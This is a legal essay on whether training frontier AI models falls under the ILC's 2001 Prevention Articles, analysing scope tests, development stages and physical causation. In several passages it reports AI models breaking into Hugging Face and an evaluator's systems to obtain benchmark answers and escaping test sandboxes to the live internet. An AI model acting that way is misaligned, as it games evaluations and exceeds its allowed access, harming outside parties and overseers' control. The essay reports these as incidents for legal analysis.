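# Does frontier AI training count as a hazardous activity under the International Law Commission's 2001 Prevention Articles?

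## The 2001 Prevention Articles and how frontier AI models are built

The Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities (the Prevention Articles) are 19 provisions that the International Law Commission (ILC), a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. They cover lawful activities that could do significant harm in another country, such as a chemical works on an international river. The government of the country where such an activity takes place should find out about the risk, keep it under control, and warn and consult the countries exposed to it. The ILC also adopted a commentary that explains each article. Neither the Articles nor the commentary mentions artificial intelligence (AI). It is an open question whether the Articles cover the training of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time.

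### Why the ILC wrote rules for lawful activities

The International Law Commission (ILC) codifies international law, by stating more precisely the rules that states already follow, and develops it where the law is missing or immature. Its projects usually combine the two tasks, according to its own *About the Commission*. Under its statute (1947), it has thirty-four members with recognized competence in international law. In 1955 it began work on state responsibility, the law on what follows when a state breaks an international obligation. Pemmaraju (2023) recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that this work did not cover cases where a state breaks no rule and takes due care but still causes significant harm abroad. Roberto Ago, then the special rapporteur on state responsibility (the member who leads the drafting on a topic), thought that harm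 from lawful activities such as nuclear and space operations rested on an "entirely different basis", namely risk, and deserved separate study. The ILC put the subject on its agenda in 1978. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first special rapporteur on the subject, wanted to help states regulate dangerous activities "without recourse to prohibition".

The topic covered both preventing harm and sharing the loss when harm occurred, and disagreement about loss-sharing delayed work on prevention. In 1997 the ILC split the two, took prevention first, and appointed Pemmaraju Sreenivasa Rao, who also wrote the 2023 account, as special rapporteur. His reports to the ILC appear under the surname Rao. Some governments disliked the split. Rao (1999), in *Second report on international liability for injurious consequences*, recorded that Tanzania and Mongolia found it hard to imagine legal consequences for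 a failure of prevention that caused no damage, while the United Kingdom and Austria thought such a failure could trigger ordinary state responsibility. The ILC adopted a first version in 1998 and the final 19 articles in 2001, drafted as a framework convention, a treaty of general duties. Loss-sharing became the subject of a separate set of principles in 2006. States have not turned the Articles into a treaty, so any binding force they have today comes mainly from customary international law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law.

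### The four tests of Article 1

In the words of Article 1, the Articles apply to "activities not prohibited by international law" that involve "a risk of causing significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences". The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) breaks the scope down into four tests:

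1. International law does not prohibit the activity.
2. Someone plans the activity or carries it out in the territory of a state, or otherwise under a state's jurisdiction or control.
3. The activity involves a risk of significant transboundary harm.
4. The harm would come about through the physical consequences of the activity.

An activity that meets all four tests counts as a hazardous activity under the Articles. The state identified by the second test is the "state of origin". A "state likely to be affected" is one whose territory, or another place under its jurisdiction or control, is exposed to the risk, whether or not it borders the state of origin.

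Article 2 and its commentary define the other terms. Harm means harm to people, property or the environment. It is significant if it is more than detectable and can be measured by objective standards, though it need not be "serious" or "substantial" (paragraph 4 of the commentary to Article 2). The risk may be a high probability of significant harm, a low probability of disastrous harm, or a combination in between. A low probability of disastrous harm is typical of ultra-hazardous activities. The ILC included the fourth test to keep the subject manageable by excluding harm that one state's monetary, socio-economic or similar policies cause in another (paragraph 16 of the commentary to Article 1).

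"Ultrahazardous" is also a term in American tort law, the law of compensation for private wrongs, and people already apply it to AI. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, uses it to settle who should pay when a model causes harm. The ILC used the term for a different purpose, since its Articles concern what a government does before any harm happens. An activity can fall within the Articles without being ultrahazardous.

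### No rule of international law prohibits training

The first test is easily met, because no treaty prohibits training AI models in general, and governments openly allow it, so no customary prohibition has formed. The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) identifies as the first binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union were among the first to sign. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to *Part 4*, a survey of global AI regulation by the law firm RPC. The convention aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover most of what happens before release, because it excludes research and development on systems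 not yet available for general use, unless testing them could interfere with those three values, according to the news item *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*.

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence. *Article VIII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty would restrict research that improves the methods for making frontier models. Neither proposal is law. Talks in Geneva on a treaty about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention ended without agreement on 21 November 2026, after the United States, Russia and others expressed reservations (News On Japan, *International Treaty to Regulate AI Weapons Fails to Reach Agreement*). That treaty would have limited one use of AI without restricting training.

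A government that trained a model to develop biological weapons would breach the treaty that bans them, but that ban applies to the weapons programme, not to model training in general. Some lawyers believe that international law already requires states to regulate AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, derive this duty from the human right to life and from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against potentially irreversible harm. If they are right, a state that fails to regulate AI breaks the law, but the training itself remains lawful and so still meets the first test.

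Coverage by the Articles would not make frontier AI training a prohibited activity. The International Law Commission wrote in paragraph 6 of the commentary to Article 1 that a state's failure to carry out its duty of prevention does not imply that the activity is prohibited, although the failure may engage that state's responsibility. States likely to be affected gain a right to take part in managing the risk, but not a veto over the activity. A state can rely on the Articles without first settling whether the activity is prohibited, because it keeps the right to argue later that it was.

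The International Law Commission (ILC) slightly changed paragraph 6 before adoption. Its June 2001 draft allowed an affected state to demand preventive measures whether or not the activity was prohibited, while the final text allows this "although the activity itself is not prohibited". If states one day banned some kinds of frontier training, the more natural reading of the final wording is that the Articles would not cover a banned training run, which would instead fall under the ordinary law of state responsibility. This is an inference from the text, as the ILC did not discuss such a case.

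### What the state of origin would have to do

For an activity that passes the four tests, the state of origin takes on a duty of due diligence. It must make the effort expected of a good government, and other states judge it by its conduct and not by whether harm occurred. The text in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), read with the commentary, gives this sequence:

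- Identify the activities that carry such a risk, and go on looking for them (Article 3, with paragraph 5 of its commentary).
- Assess the possible transboundary harm before deciding whether to permit the activity (Article 7).
- Authorize: require the government's prior permission for the activity and for any major change in it (Article 6).
- Notify the states likely to be affected, send them the assessment, and wait up to six months for their response before deciding (Article 8).
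- Consult those states about preventive measures if any of them asks (Article 9).
- Exchange information for as long as the activity lasts (Article 12).
- Prepare contingency plans, and warn other states without delay in an emergency (Articles 16 and 17).

The history of the duty to identify risky activities bears on AI because a government may know much less than a company about what the company is building. Pemmaraju traces the problem to the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, from a plant that an American corporation controlled. Developing countries feared that they would be held responsible for risks they could not discover. In 1989 Julio Barbosa, who had succeeded Quentin-Baxter as special rapporteur, proposed that the duties should bind a state only if it "knew or had means of knowing" about the activity. He later turned this into a presumption that the state did know, but the same countries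 were still dissatisfied. Under the final commentary, a state does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, but it must take appropriate measures to find risky activities rather than wait to be told about them.

### Why the Articles have no list of activities

During the drafting, some suggested that the ILC attach a list of hazardous activities, which states could lengthen or shorten over time. Other instruments have such lists. For instance, an appendix to the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context includes crude oil refineries, thermal power stations and plants that produce enriched nuclear fuel.

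The International Law Commission declined to list hazardous activities and gave two reasons in paragraph 4 of the commentary to Article 1. First, any list would probably be incomplete and would date quickly "in the light of fast evolving technology". Second, an activity's risk depends mainly on the particular application, the context and the manner of operation, which a generic list could not capture. The exceptions to this second point are certain ultra-hazardous activities, most of which have special rules of their own, as in the nuclear field and outer space. States can still name activities in their own laws or in regional and bilateral agreements (paragraph 5).

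This is why the text can cover a technology that did not exist in 2001. An activity only has to pass the four tests, whether or not the ILC had it in mind. But the ILC's second reason makes it harder to treat all AI training as hazardous. If risk depends on application and context, "training an AI model" may be too broad a description to carry a risk of its own, just as "operating a factory" would be. Training produces both small models that sort photographs and frontier models that can find and exploit software flaws. Anyone arguing for coverage has to identify which training runs are hazardous and explain what makes them different.

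### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run is the computing process that sets or further adjusts these weights. As of late 2026, the work usually has five stages.

The first is pretraining, in which the developer collects a very large amount of text, computer code, images and other data and cuts it into small units called tokens. The network predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the real token and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This is repeated over trillions of tokens, on tens of thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. A common approximation of the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP),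 is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 40 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Some laws use training compute as a threshold. Physically, pretraining consists of chips in a data centre drawing electricity and giving off heat, and it produces a computer file.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program. An automatic check, another model or a person scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many tasks let the model run code and use software tools over a long series of steps, normally in an isolated computing environment. A model may therefore act on computer systems while it is still being trained.

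Developers then test the model, often with outside evaluators, to find out what it can do and whether it could help someone attack computer networks or make a weapon. Testing can itself go wrong. Porcaro cites a July 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. According to the report, a model tried to break into the institute's evaluation systems during a test, looking for answers to a benchmark that was impossible to solve.

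Internal use is a developer's use of its own model that it has not released and may never release. Staff may give the model access to the company's code and computers and let it work for long stretches as an agent, a system that carries out tasks through its own sequence of actions. Outsiders may not know the model exists.

Developers give outsiders access to a model in one of two ways. They can offer it as a hosted service, which keeps the weights on computers they control and lets them restrict or withdraw the model later. If they publish the weights instead, anyone in any country can copy and run them, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

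In practice, the stages overlap. Developers test unfinished models and use them internally before training ends, and they continue training models after release. Harm can also occur before release. In another incident that Porcaro discusses, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The known loss was small, mainly the answers to a benchmark, but OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible.

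### Who trains these models, and where

A handful of companies build frontier AI models, nearly all of them in the United States and China. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are American, and Chatham House notes that the United States hosts many of the world's largest AI companies. Among Chinese developers, Druzin and colleagues highlight DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models challenged the dominance of the American firms and intensified competition between the two countries.

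The second test of Article 1, the link to a state, is usually easy to meet. The International Law Commission treated territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction (paragraph 8 of the commentary to Article 1), and a data centre is in some state's territory. If an American company trains a model in the United States, the United States is the state of origin.

It is less clear which state has the duties when a company headquartered in one country rents or builds a data centre in another. Where jurisdictions compete, the territorial one prevails, which points to the country hosting the data centre. But the state of origin is also the one where an activity is "planned", and under paragraph 11 states with concurrent jurisdiction must comply individually and, when appropriate, jointly. These passages suggest that both countries could owe duties, the host because the chips run there and the home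 state because the company designs and directs the training run from there. The commentary contains no example close enough to settle the question. Either way, at least one state has the duties, and for most frontier training that state is the United States or China. The United States is a federal state, and in 1998 Rao recorded its government's view that such states, which share regulatory authority between levels of government, would struggle to implement the Articles effectively.

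### The question that remains

Very little published work applies the Articles to AI in detail, and recent legal writing has mostly taken other approaches. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) examines liability and compensation after AI has caused harm across borders, which corresponds to the half of the topic that the ILC set aside in 1997. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton 2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Any argument for or against coverage therefore has to rely largely on the text of the Articles and the commentary.

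Training a frontier model ordinarily meets the first two tests, so the remaining question is whether it involves a risk of significant transboundary harm through its physical consequences. The answer depends first on whether the activity is the training run alone or a single undertaking that includes the testing, internal use and release that follow, because the legal analysis differs greatly between the two. It also depends on the physical link between training and harm, since training immediately produces a file of numbers, and any injury abroad would come through software, networks and often other people's decisions. Finally, it depends on the level of risk, which a government would have to judge before the run begins, when nobody yet knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do.

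## Which stage of AI development is the activity: training, testing, internal use or release

The Prevention Articles apply to activities that someone plans or carries out in a particular place, but they do not define "activity". The examples in the commentary are mostly installations and operations that go on for years, such as a smelter, a reservoir or a store of weapons. Developing a frontier model also takes a long time, and the stages may take place in different countries. The stage that counts as the activity determines which government has the duties and when they begin. If the activity starts with training, the government must assess the risk before the training run, but if it starts with release, the government can wait until testers have examined the model.

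ILC members once considered dangerous things as well as activities. Ahmed Mahiou, a member from Algeria, said that most transboundary harm arose from "activities or things involving risk", according to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2048th meeting* (1988). Barbosa, then the special rapporteur, had proposed identifying risk by the physical characteristics of the thing or activity. The final Articles mention only activities. A file of model weights is a thing, so under their text it is not itself a hazardous activity, although making, running or publishing it might be.

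### Where each stage takes place

Article 2(d) defines the state of origin by where an activity is "planned" or "carried out". The table applies that definition to each stage. Its entries are inferences from the text, because the ILC did not discuss software.

| Stage | What happens | Where | State of origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Chips set and adjust the weights; in reinforcement learning the model also carries out tasks | The data centre, often under the direction of staff elsewhere | The state hosting the data centre, possibly with the state where the company plans the run |
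| Testing | The developer or an outside evaluator runs the model on set tasks | The developer's or evaluator's computers | The state hosting those computers, possibly with the state where the tester plans the work |
| Internal use | Staff let the model work on the company's own code and systems | The company's data centres and offices | The state or states hosting them |
| Hosted service | The developer runs the model in answer to outsiders' requests | The data centre that handles the request | The state hosting it; the user's state for what the user does |
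| Release of weights | The developer puts copies on a public server | Where the developer decides on and makes the upload, and where the server stands | The developer's state, possibly with the server's state |
| Use by a buyer abroad | The buyer runs its own copy | The buyer's computers | The buyer's state |

A hosted model often runs in a different country from the one where it was trained, because developers copy the weights to data centres near their customers. Each host country becomes a state of origin for the computing in its territory. Publishing weights can also involve two countries. Chinese developers commonly upload their models to Hugging Face, an American company, so a developer may plan and carry out a release in China while servers in another country distribute the copies.

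The choice of stage can decide whether harm is transboundary. Under Article 2(c), transboundary harm is harm in a state other than the state of origin. Suppose a French hospital runs its own copy of an American model, and the model disables the hospital's equipment. The harm is transboundary if the activity is the training in the United States. If the activity is the hospital's use, France is the state of origin, so the harm is domestic and the Articles do not apply.

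### The argument that danger begins only with use

The argument for excluding training is that a training run is only computation on chips in a building, which injures nobody abroad, and the finished model does nothing until someone runs it. On this view, a government that wants to prevent harm should regulate testing, use and release, not training.

Paragraph 17 of the commentary to Article 1 gives this view some support. In it, the International Law Commission wrote that stockpiling weapons does not entail that anyone will put them to "a belligerent use". A weapons store can still fall within the Articles, but only because the explosives might go off by accident. By the same reasoning, making a model does not entail that someone will misuse it. Porcaro, who wants American courts to treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, also focuses on the later stages. Porcaro's proposal would make the company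 hosting a model and the person using it jointly liable for harm from testing or using the model, and does not treat training as a separate ground of liability.

The argument applies well to pretraining, in which the network only predicts tokens, but much less well to reinforcement learning, in which the model already runs code and uses software tools. So if danger begins when a model starts to act, it begins partway through training.

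### The OpenAI incidents and pauses of 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 test the argument in practice. In July, models that the company was testing on cyberattack tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, according to OpenAI (2026). The models took test answers from Hugging Face's production database to do well on the evaluation. They also gained access to four accounts on four other online services, in two cases only to read data. The damage was to the security of other companies' systems and the confidentiality of their data, and OpenAI reported no injuries or physical damage.

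The harm to outsiders came at least in part from a prototype that OpenAI had built for internal research and never intended to release, so a rule that applied only from release would not have covered that prototype. OpenAI's next steps are better evidence for the other side. The company deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. The weights that had helped to break into another company's servers were then a file in storage, and the main remaining danger was that someone might steal or reactivate them.

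OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It did so because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability in OpenAI's safety rules. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, but the largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described growing scrutiny of several frontier developers after models escaped their test environments.

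In its explanation, OpenAI acknowledged that building and testing its models in-house becomes riskier as they become more capable. It had considered frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal use of frontier models its highest-risk work, because both can combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. The explanation does not mention pretraining. A developer's view of its own risks does not settle a legal question, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to play down any danger in training and instead accepted delay and expense. It estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

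The second incident, on 20 September, happened during training. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that an agent in a search task was supposed to use a stored copy of the web but reached the live internet and used a public chatbot service. IANS reported no damage. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It acknowledged that its safety case, the reasoned argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Later that month, Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported that the company would no longer allow frontier models internet access during training.

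The two incidents show that a model can affect outsiders before release, but neither proves that training causes significant transboundary harm. OpenAI's July account does not say where the affected servers were, so it does not establish that any harm crossed a border. Whether stolen data and compromised accounts count as harm through physical consequences is a separate question. The incidents also show that the risk depends heavily on how the activity is carried out, which the ILC considered one of the main sources of risk. For this purpose, a reinforcement learning run connected to the internet is a different activity from the same run with no route to outside systems.

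### Whether pretraining belongs to a larger activity

Pretraining is harder to classify, because the incidents give no reason to think that it endangers anyone by itself. A government could treat it as outside the Articles and step in when the developer starts letting the model act. Article 6(1)(c) supports this approach by requiring authorization for a planned change to a harmless activity that would bring it within the Articles. So does paragraph 15 of the commentary to Article 1, where the ILC accepted that an activity with no risk at first may become risky later, as when an earthquake weakens a safe reservoir.

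The alternative is to treat the whole sequence as one activity, with pretraining as its first part. The word "planned" in Article 2(d) favours this reading. Developers pretrain a model in order to use it, so they plan reinforcement learning, testing and some kind of use from the beginning. Reinforcement learning is therefore the next step in the developer's own project, unlike an earthquake, which is an outside event that changes a reservoir's risk.

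Governments already treat other projects this way. A dam poses no flood risk from its reservoir until the reservoir is filled, but officials assess construction and operation together because the design is much harder to change once the dam is built. In the 2010 Pulp Mills case, the International Court of Justice considered a similar sequence involving two mills that Uruguay had authorized on a river it shares with Argentina. As Pemmaraju recounts, the Court required notification before any decision on the plan's environmental viability, and found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties but not its substantive ones. The pollution Argentina feared would have come from running the mills, but the duty to inform arose before Uruguay let the companies build them. That duty came from a treaty between the two countries, so the case is an analogy and does not decide how to read the Articles.

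The single-activity reading is the stronger one when the company that trains a model also intends to run it, but it is weaker when the work passes between companies. Many businesses train a published model further on their own data and use it in ways the original developer never planned. Their work is a new activity, with its own operator and often its own state of origin. The reading also covers only what the developer plans. A university that trained a model to study the training process, and kept it from acting on anything, would be doing little more than the harmless computation described in the opposing argument.

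### An exported model: activity or product

Release raises a different problem because a model that leaves the country resembles an export, and the law distinguishes an activity from the goods it produces. Running a pesticide factory is an activity. If the factory's tanks burst into a river, the country downstream can invoke the Articles against the country where the factory stands. If the factory sells its pesticide abroad and a farmer there poisons a well with it, the immediate cause is the farmer's spraying, which is an activity in the farmer's country. States have dealt with dangerous goods in separate treaties, which rely on the importing country's consent.

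The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 covers trade in certain hazardous chemicals and pesticides. For each chemical on the treaty's list, every member country decides whether to accept imports, refuse them or set conditions. The exporting country must ensure that its exporters respect that decision. A country that refuses a chemical must refuse it from every source and stop producing it for domestic use, so that it cannot use the treaty to protect its own manufacturers.

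The Basel Convention of 1989 applies a stricter procedure to hazardous wastes. The exporting country must notify the importing country and any transit country of a planned shipment, and must not let it start until the importing country has consented in writing. If the parties cannot dispose of the waste as their contract requires, and nobody can find a sound alternative, the exporting country must ensure that the exporter takes the waste back.

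Both treaties let the receiving country refuse a shipment, whereas the Articles give a state likely to be affected no veto. The difference makes sense, because vetoing a factory next door would mean controlling another country's territory rather than one's own border.

Neither convention covers model weights, because they are not chemicals or waste. Their method of asking the importing country for consent could work for some exports of AI. A government can forbid a foreign company to offer a hosted service to its residents, or bar its own agencies from buying a licence. The method fails for weights that a developer publishes online, because there is no shipment to stop and no single importing country to ask. It also does not protect third countries. If one government consents to a model and a resident then uses it to attack a hospital in another country, the government that consented does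 not bear the harm.

An exported model can be classified in two ways under the Articles. One is to treat it as a product. Training and releasing the model are then activities in the developer's country. Once a foreign buyer has a copy, running it is the buyer's activity, and the buyer's government has the duties under the Articles for that activity. This fits the text, which refers only to activities. It also prevents the Articles from covering cars, kitchen knives and most industrial machinery, as they would if a country remained answerable for everything that foreigners did with its exports.

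The other classification treats the weights as a lasting result of the training. Article 12 requires the states concerned to exchange information while an activity lasts and, where they consider it appropriate, after it ends. In paragraph 7 of its commentary, the ILC explained that the duty to exchange information after an activity ends applies where the activity leaves behind "by-products or materials associated with the activity" that need monitoring, such as nuclear waste. In such cases the duties of the state of origin do not end with the activity. Model weights resemble nuclear waste in that they can remain dangerous for years after the training run stops, and someone has to guard them.

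The comparison between model weights and nuclear waste has weaknesses. Waste is an unwanted by-product, while the weights are the purpose of training, although the ILC's phrase "materials associated with the activity" is broad enough to cover more than waste. Nuclear waste also usually stays where the operator put it, so the state of origin can inspect the site. A state cannot monitor copies of a model on thousands of private computers abroad, and the duty of due diligence does not require impossible measures.

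Custody of the model's weights is a workable way to separate an activity's lasting results from its products, though the ILC did not draw such a line. While the developer holds the weights, whether in storage, in internal use or behind a hosted service, they are a lasting result of its activity, and its government can require it to protect them and monitor their use. Once a foreign buyer runs an independent copy, the weights are better classified as a product. The release itself still takes place in the developer's country, and any preventive duty that applies to it must be met before the release, because nobody can recall the copies.

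### A company in state A, a data centre in state B and users in state C

Suppose a company headquartered in state A designs a model there, trains it in a data centre in state B, and offers it from that data centre to users in state C. State B has duties if the activity passes the other tests, because the training takes place on its territory, even if the company is foreign and its engineers direct the work from abroad. B must then require authorization for the activity. C is a state likely to be affected if the model exposes people or property there to the risk.

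The International Law Commission recognized an exception where international law limits a state's authority over its own territory. It gave the example of a foreign ship in innocent passage through coastal waters, where the flag state has the duties. An ordinary data centre has no such status, but two governments could create something close to it by agreement. Estonia keeps copies of state data in a data centre in Luxembourg under a 2017 treaty that makes the premises inviolable. If B gave A comparable rights over a training facility, there would be a stronger case for treating A, rather than B, as the state of origin.

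State A's position without such an agreement is less certain, and the term "control" does not clarify it. In paragraph 12 of the commentary to Article 1, the ILC used the word for a state that exercises power over a place without lawful title to it, as South Africa did in Namibia. The company's control of the training run, or of a data centre, is not control by its home state in that sense.

"Jurisdiction" is more promising because, under paragraph 9, it extends beyond a state's territory to activities over which international law authorizes the state to exercise its authority. States sometimes regulate what companies incorporated under their laws do abroad, so A, where the company planned the run, may also have jurisdiction over it. But in its June 2001 draft, the International Law Commission explained that it had added the word "territory" because of uncertainty over how far a state may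 regulate activities outside its borders. It dropped that explanation from the final commentary without resolving the uncertainty.

If A does have jurisdiction, two rules in the commentary seem to conflict. The territorial state prevails where jurisdictions compete, yet states with concurrent jurisdiction must each comply. The rules are consistent if "competing" means that the two governments' demands conflict. B's decision would then prevail if A ordered the company to continue a run that B had forbidden, and both states would carry out their duties where their demands were compatible. The June draft supports this interpretation. It described jurisdictions that several states may exercise in the same place because they "are not incompatible", such as those over shipping in coastal waters. The support is limited because the ILC removed that passage too.

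The hosted service continues the activity in B. The company can see requests, refuse them and close accounts, and B must supervise the service for as long as it runs. If a user in C directs the model against computers in a fourth country, C is the state of origin for the user's conduct and B is the state of origin for the computing that makes it possible. If the company then moves the weights to A and deletes every copy in B, a literal application of the nuclear-waste passage would leave B with continuing duties over a file that is no longer in its territory. It would make more sense for the duty to monitor the weights to pass to A.

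State B is in much the same position as India was before the Bhopal gas leak, when an American corporation, Union Carbide, controlled a plant on Indian soil. Hosein writes in *Unsettling* that the name Bhopal evokes both the transfer of hazardous technology to a developing country and the difficulty of deciding which national courts have jurisdiction. Pemmaraju recounts that developing countries cited their lack of knowledge and also asked why a state should answer for an activity when it had no real or effective control over how the operator managed the risk.

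The victims at Bhopal were in India, so with India as the state of origin the disaster was not transboundary. The same deaths would have counted as harm in another state if the ILC had made the corporation's home country the state of origin, but the final text kept territory as the dominant test. In the 1988 debate, Gudmundur Eiriksson, a member from Iceland, accepted that accountability was "a territorial matter", while sympathizing with the concern about extraterritorial jurisdiction. The ILC answered the developing countries' concern mainly by adjusting the standard of care. A less wealthy state need not supervise as thoroughly as a rich one, but it must still be vigilant and monitor hazardous activities on its territory. It meets its obligation by setting suitable rules for private operators and applying them, and does not have to run the activity itself.

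A host country can measure a data centre's electricity use and count its chips, but it can't learn much from these about what the model can do. B could learn more from the company's test results and plans, which are probably in A, and can demand them as a condition of authorization. Article 4 requires only the state of origin and the states likely to be affected to cooperate, and paragraph 4 of its commentary merely encourages other states to do so. If A is not a state of origin, and the run does not endanger A itself, its government has no duty under the Articles to share what it knows about the model, even if it knows far more than B.

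## The requirement that harm follow from physical consequences

The requirement of physical consequences is the hardest of the four tests for AI to meet. The International Law Commission explained it in paragraphs 16 and 17 of the commentary to Article 1. The activity must "have a physical quality", and the consequences must flow from that quality. The link must also arise, or be capable of arising, "out of the very nature of the activity". Under paragraph 16, the activity must have physical consequences across a border, and these must "in turn" result in significant harm.

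The smelter at Trail in Canada, whose fumes led to an arbitration with the United States, is a clear case of harm that follows from physical consequences. It gave off sulphur dioxide, which the wind carried over the border without anyone having to read or decide anything along the way. The gas damaged crops and trees, and the farmers lost money only because of that damage. The tribunal's rule, as the International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability* (1996) quotes it, forbids a state to let its territory be used to cause "injury by fumes" in another.

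### Why the ILC limited the subject to physical consequences

Much of what a government does affects other countries. When a large central bank raises interest rates, investors may pull money out of poorer countries, causing currencies to fall and employers to lay off workers there. The damage can exceed that of a burst chemical tank. Without some limit on the harms the Articles cover, a government might have had to assess each rate rise in advance and notify every country exposed to it.

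The International Law Commission required physical consequences in order to exclude harm of this kind, and considered this the most effective way to limit the scope of the Articles. Pemmaraju records that Barbosa had used the phrase "physical consequences" in a 1986 proposal. In 1996 the Commission's working group applied it to activities that risk harm and, in square brackets, to activities that carry no such risk but cause harm anyway. The Commission later dropped the bracketed category and kept the requirement of physical consequences.

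The ILC required physical consequences to exclude economic and social policy. That purpose gives some support to covering AI, because a malfunctioning computer system is not a policy. But the requirement also excludes harm unrelated to government policy if the harm has no physical cause. The drafters' purpose can help interpret unclear words, but it does not justify ignoring the word "physical" in Article 1.

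### Two phrases that the ILC removed

Earlier versions of the commentary set a stricter test than the final one. In 1998 the International Law Commission wrote that the consequence must arise from the activity "in response to a natural law" and flow from the activity's physical quality, "not from an intervening policy decision". Both phrases were still in paragraph 19 of the Commission's draft of 1 June 2001, but neither appears in paragraph 17 of the final text. According to the Commission's *Fifty-third Session (2001)*, it adopted the commentaries at meetings between 30 July and 3 August, so the phrases were removed within about two months. The final commentary gives no reason for the change.

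The ILC's deletion of "in response to a natural law" is better read as editing than as a deliberate loosening of the test. The ILC shortened other paragraphs at the same time, and it kept both the demand for a connection "of a very specific type" and the example that illustrates it. A lawyer who wants the Articles to cover AI could still argue that the ILC meant to loosen the test, because the deleted phrase suits fumes, floods and explosions, which physics and chemistry explain completely, better than it suits harm caused by software. Software runs on circuits that obey natural laws, but nobody would explain an attack on a hospital's computers that way.

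The other deletion makes the case for coverage slightly harder. When the drafts still contained the phrase "policy decision", a lawyer could argue that only a government's choice, and not a private criminal's, interrupts the chain between activity and harm. The final text provides no basis for that distinction, because its test is whether the harm flows from the physical quality of the activity, no matter who makes the intervening choice.

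### Stockpiled weapons as a comparison for AI

The International Law Commission (ILC) kept the example of a weapons store, which the Articles cover because it might explode by accident, not because an army might use the weapons in war. The ILC's stated reason was the "explosive or incendiary properties of the materials stored". Stored shells could kill the same people across a border in either case, but only in an accident would the deaths result from the properties of the shells rather than from a separate decision to fire them.

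Harm from AI can resemble either case in the example. Directing a model to attack a power station is something like firing the shells, while a model attacking the station without being told to is more like the explosion.

The comparison with an explosion is imperfect, because shells can blow up in a locked depot with nobody present, while model weights in storage do nothing. The equivalent of the unstable shell is a running model that can reach other systems. Engineers also know why explosives ignite, whereas developers cannot tell from the weights when a model will behave dangerously. That gap in knowledge need not exclude AI, because paragraph 17 requires an "inherent risk" but not a full understanding of it. Paragraph 15 adds that the Articles may come to apply when science later reveals "an inherent weakness in a structure or materials".

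A naval mine is a closer comparison for a model that acts by itself. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and in the Corfu Channel case the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the explosions because it had failed to warn of the minefield. The International Law Commission's working group relied on that judgment in 1996. Someone had laid the mines deliberately, but they could then explode without another human decision. Similarly, a developer decides to start a model on a long task with network access, and harm may follow much later without anyone choosing the victim. The Court applied a general duty to warn, not the physical-consequences test, so the comparison supports only the point about causation.

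### The narrow reading and the broad reading

On a narrow reading of the test, information is not a physical cause. Training produces numerical weights, and harm occurs only if a person or machine abroad responds to the model's output. The harm people fear does not come from the physical features of training, such as heat, noise and electricity use. This reading gives weight to the requirement that activities "themselves" have a physical quality. It also sets a clear limit on which activities count as hazardous. Without such a limit, a government might have to require authorization for chemistry textbooks and radio broadcasts.

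The best reply is that a command to a machine works differently from information given to a person. A circuit breaker opens when it receives a certain pattern of voltages, whether the signal comes from a technician, a faulty timer or a model. If a software fault opened a dam's gates and flooded the next country, the fact that the gates received a digital command would not be a reason to place the flood outside the Articles.

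Radio interference is a better analogy than a dam, since a supporter of the narrow reading could answer that a dam is dangerous because of its water and that a data centre holds nothing comparable. A transmitter that strays onto the frequency of a foreign airport's landing system sends out waves far too weak to injure anyone, and the danger lies in how the airport's equipment responds. It would be strange to deny that the interference was a physical consequence of the transmission. A harmful command sent over a network also does its damage through the response of the receiving machine.

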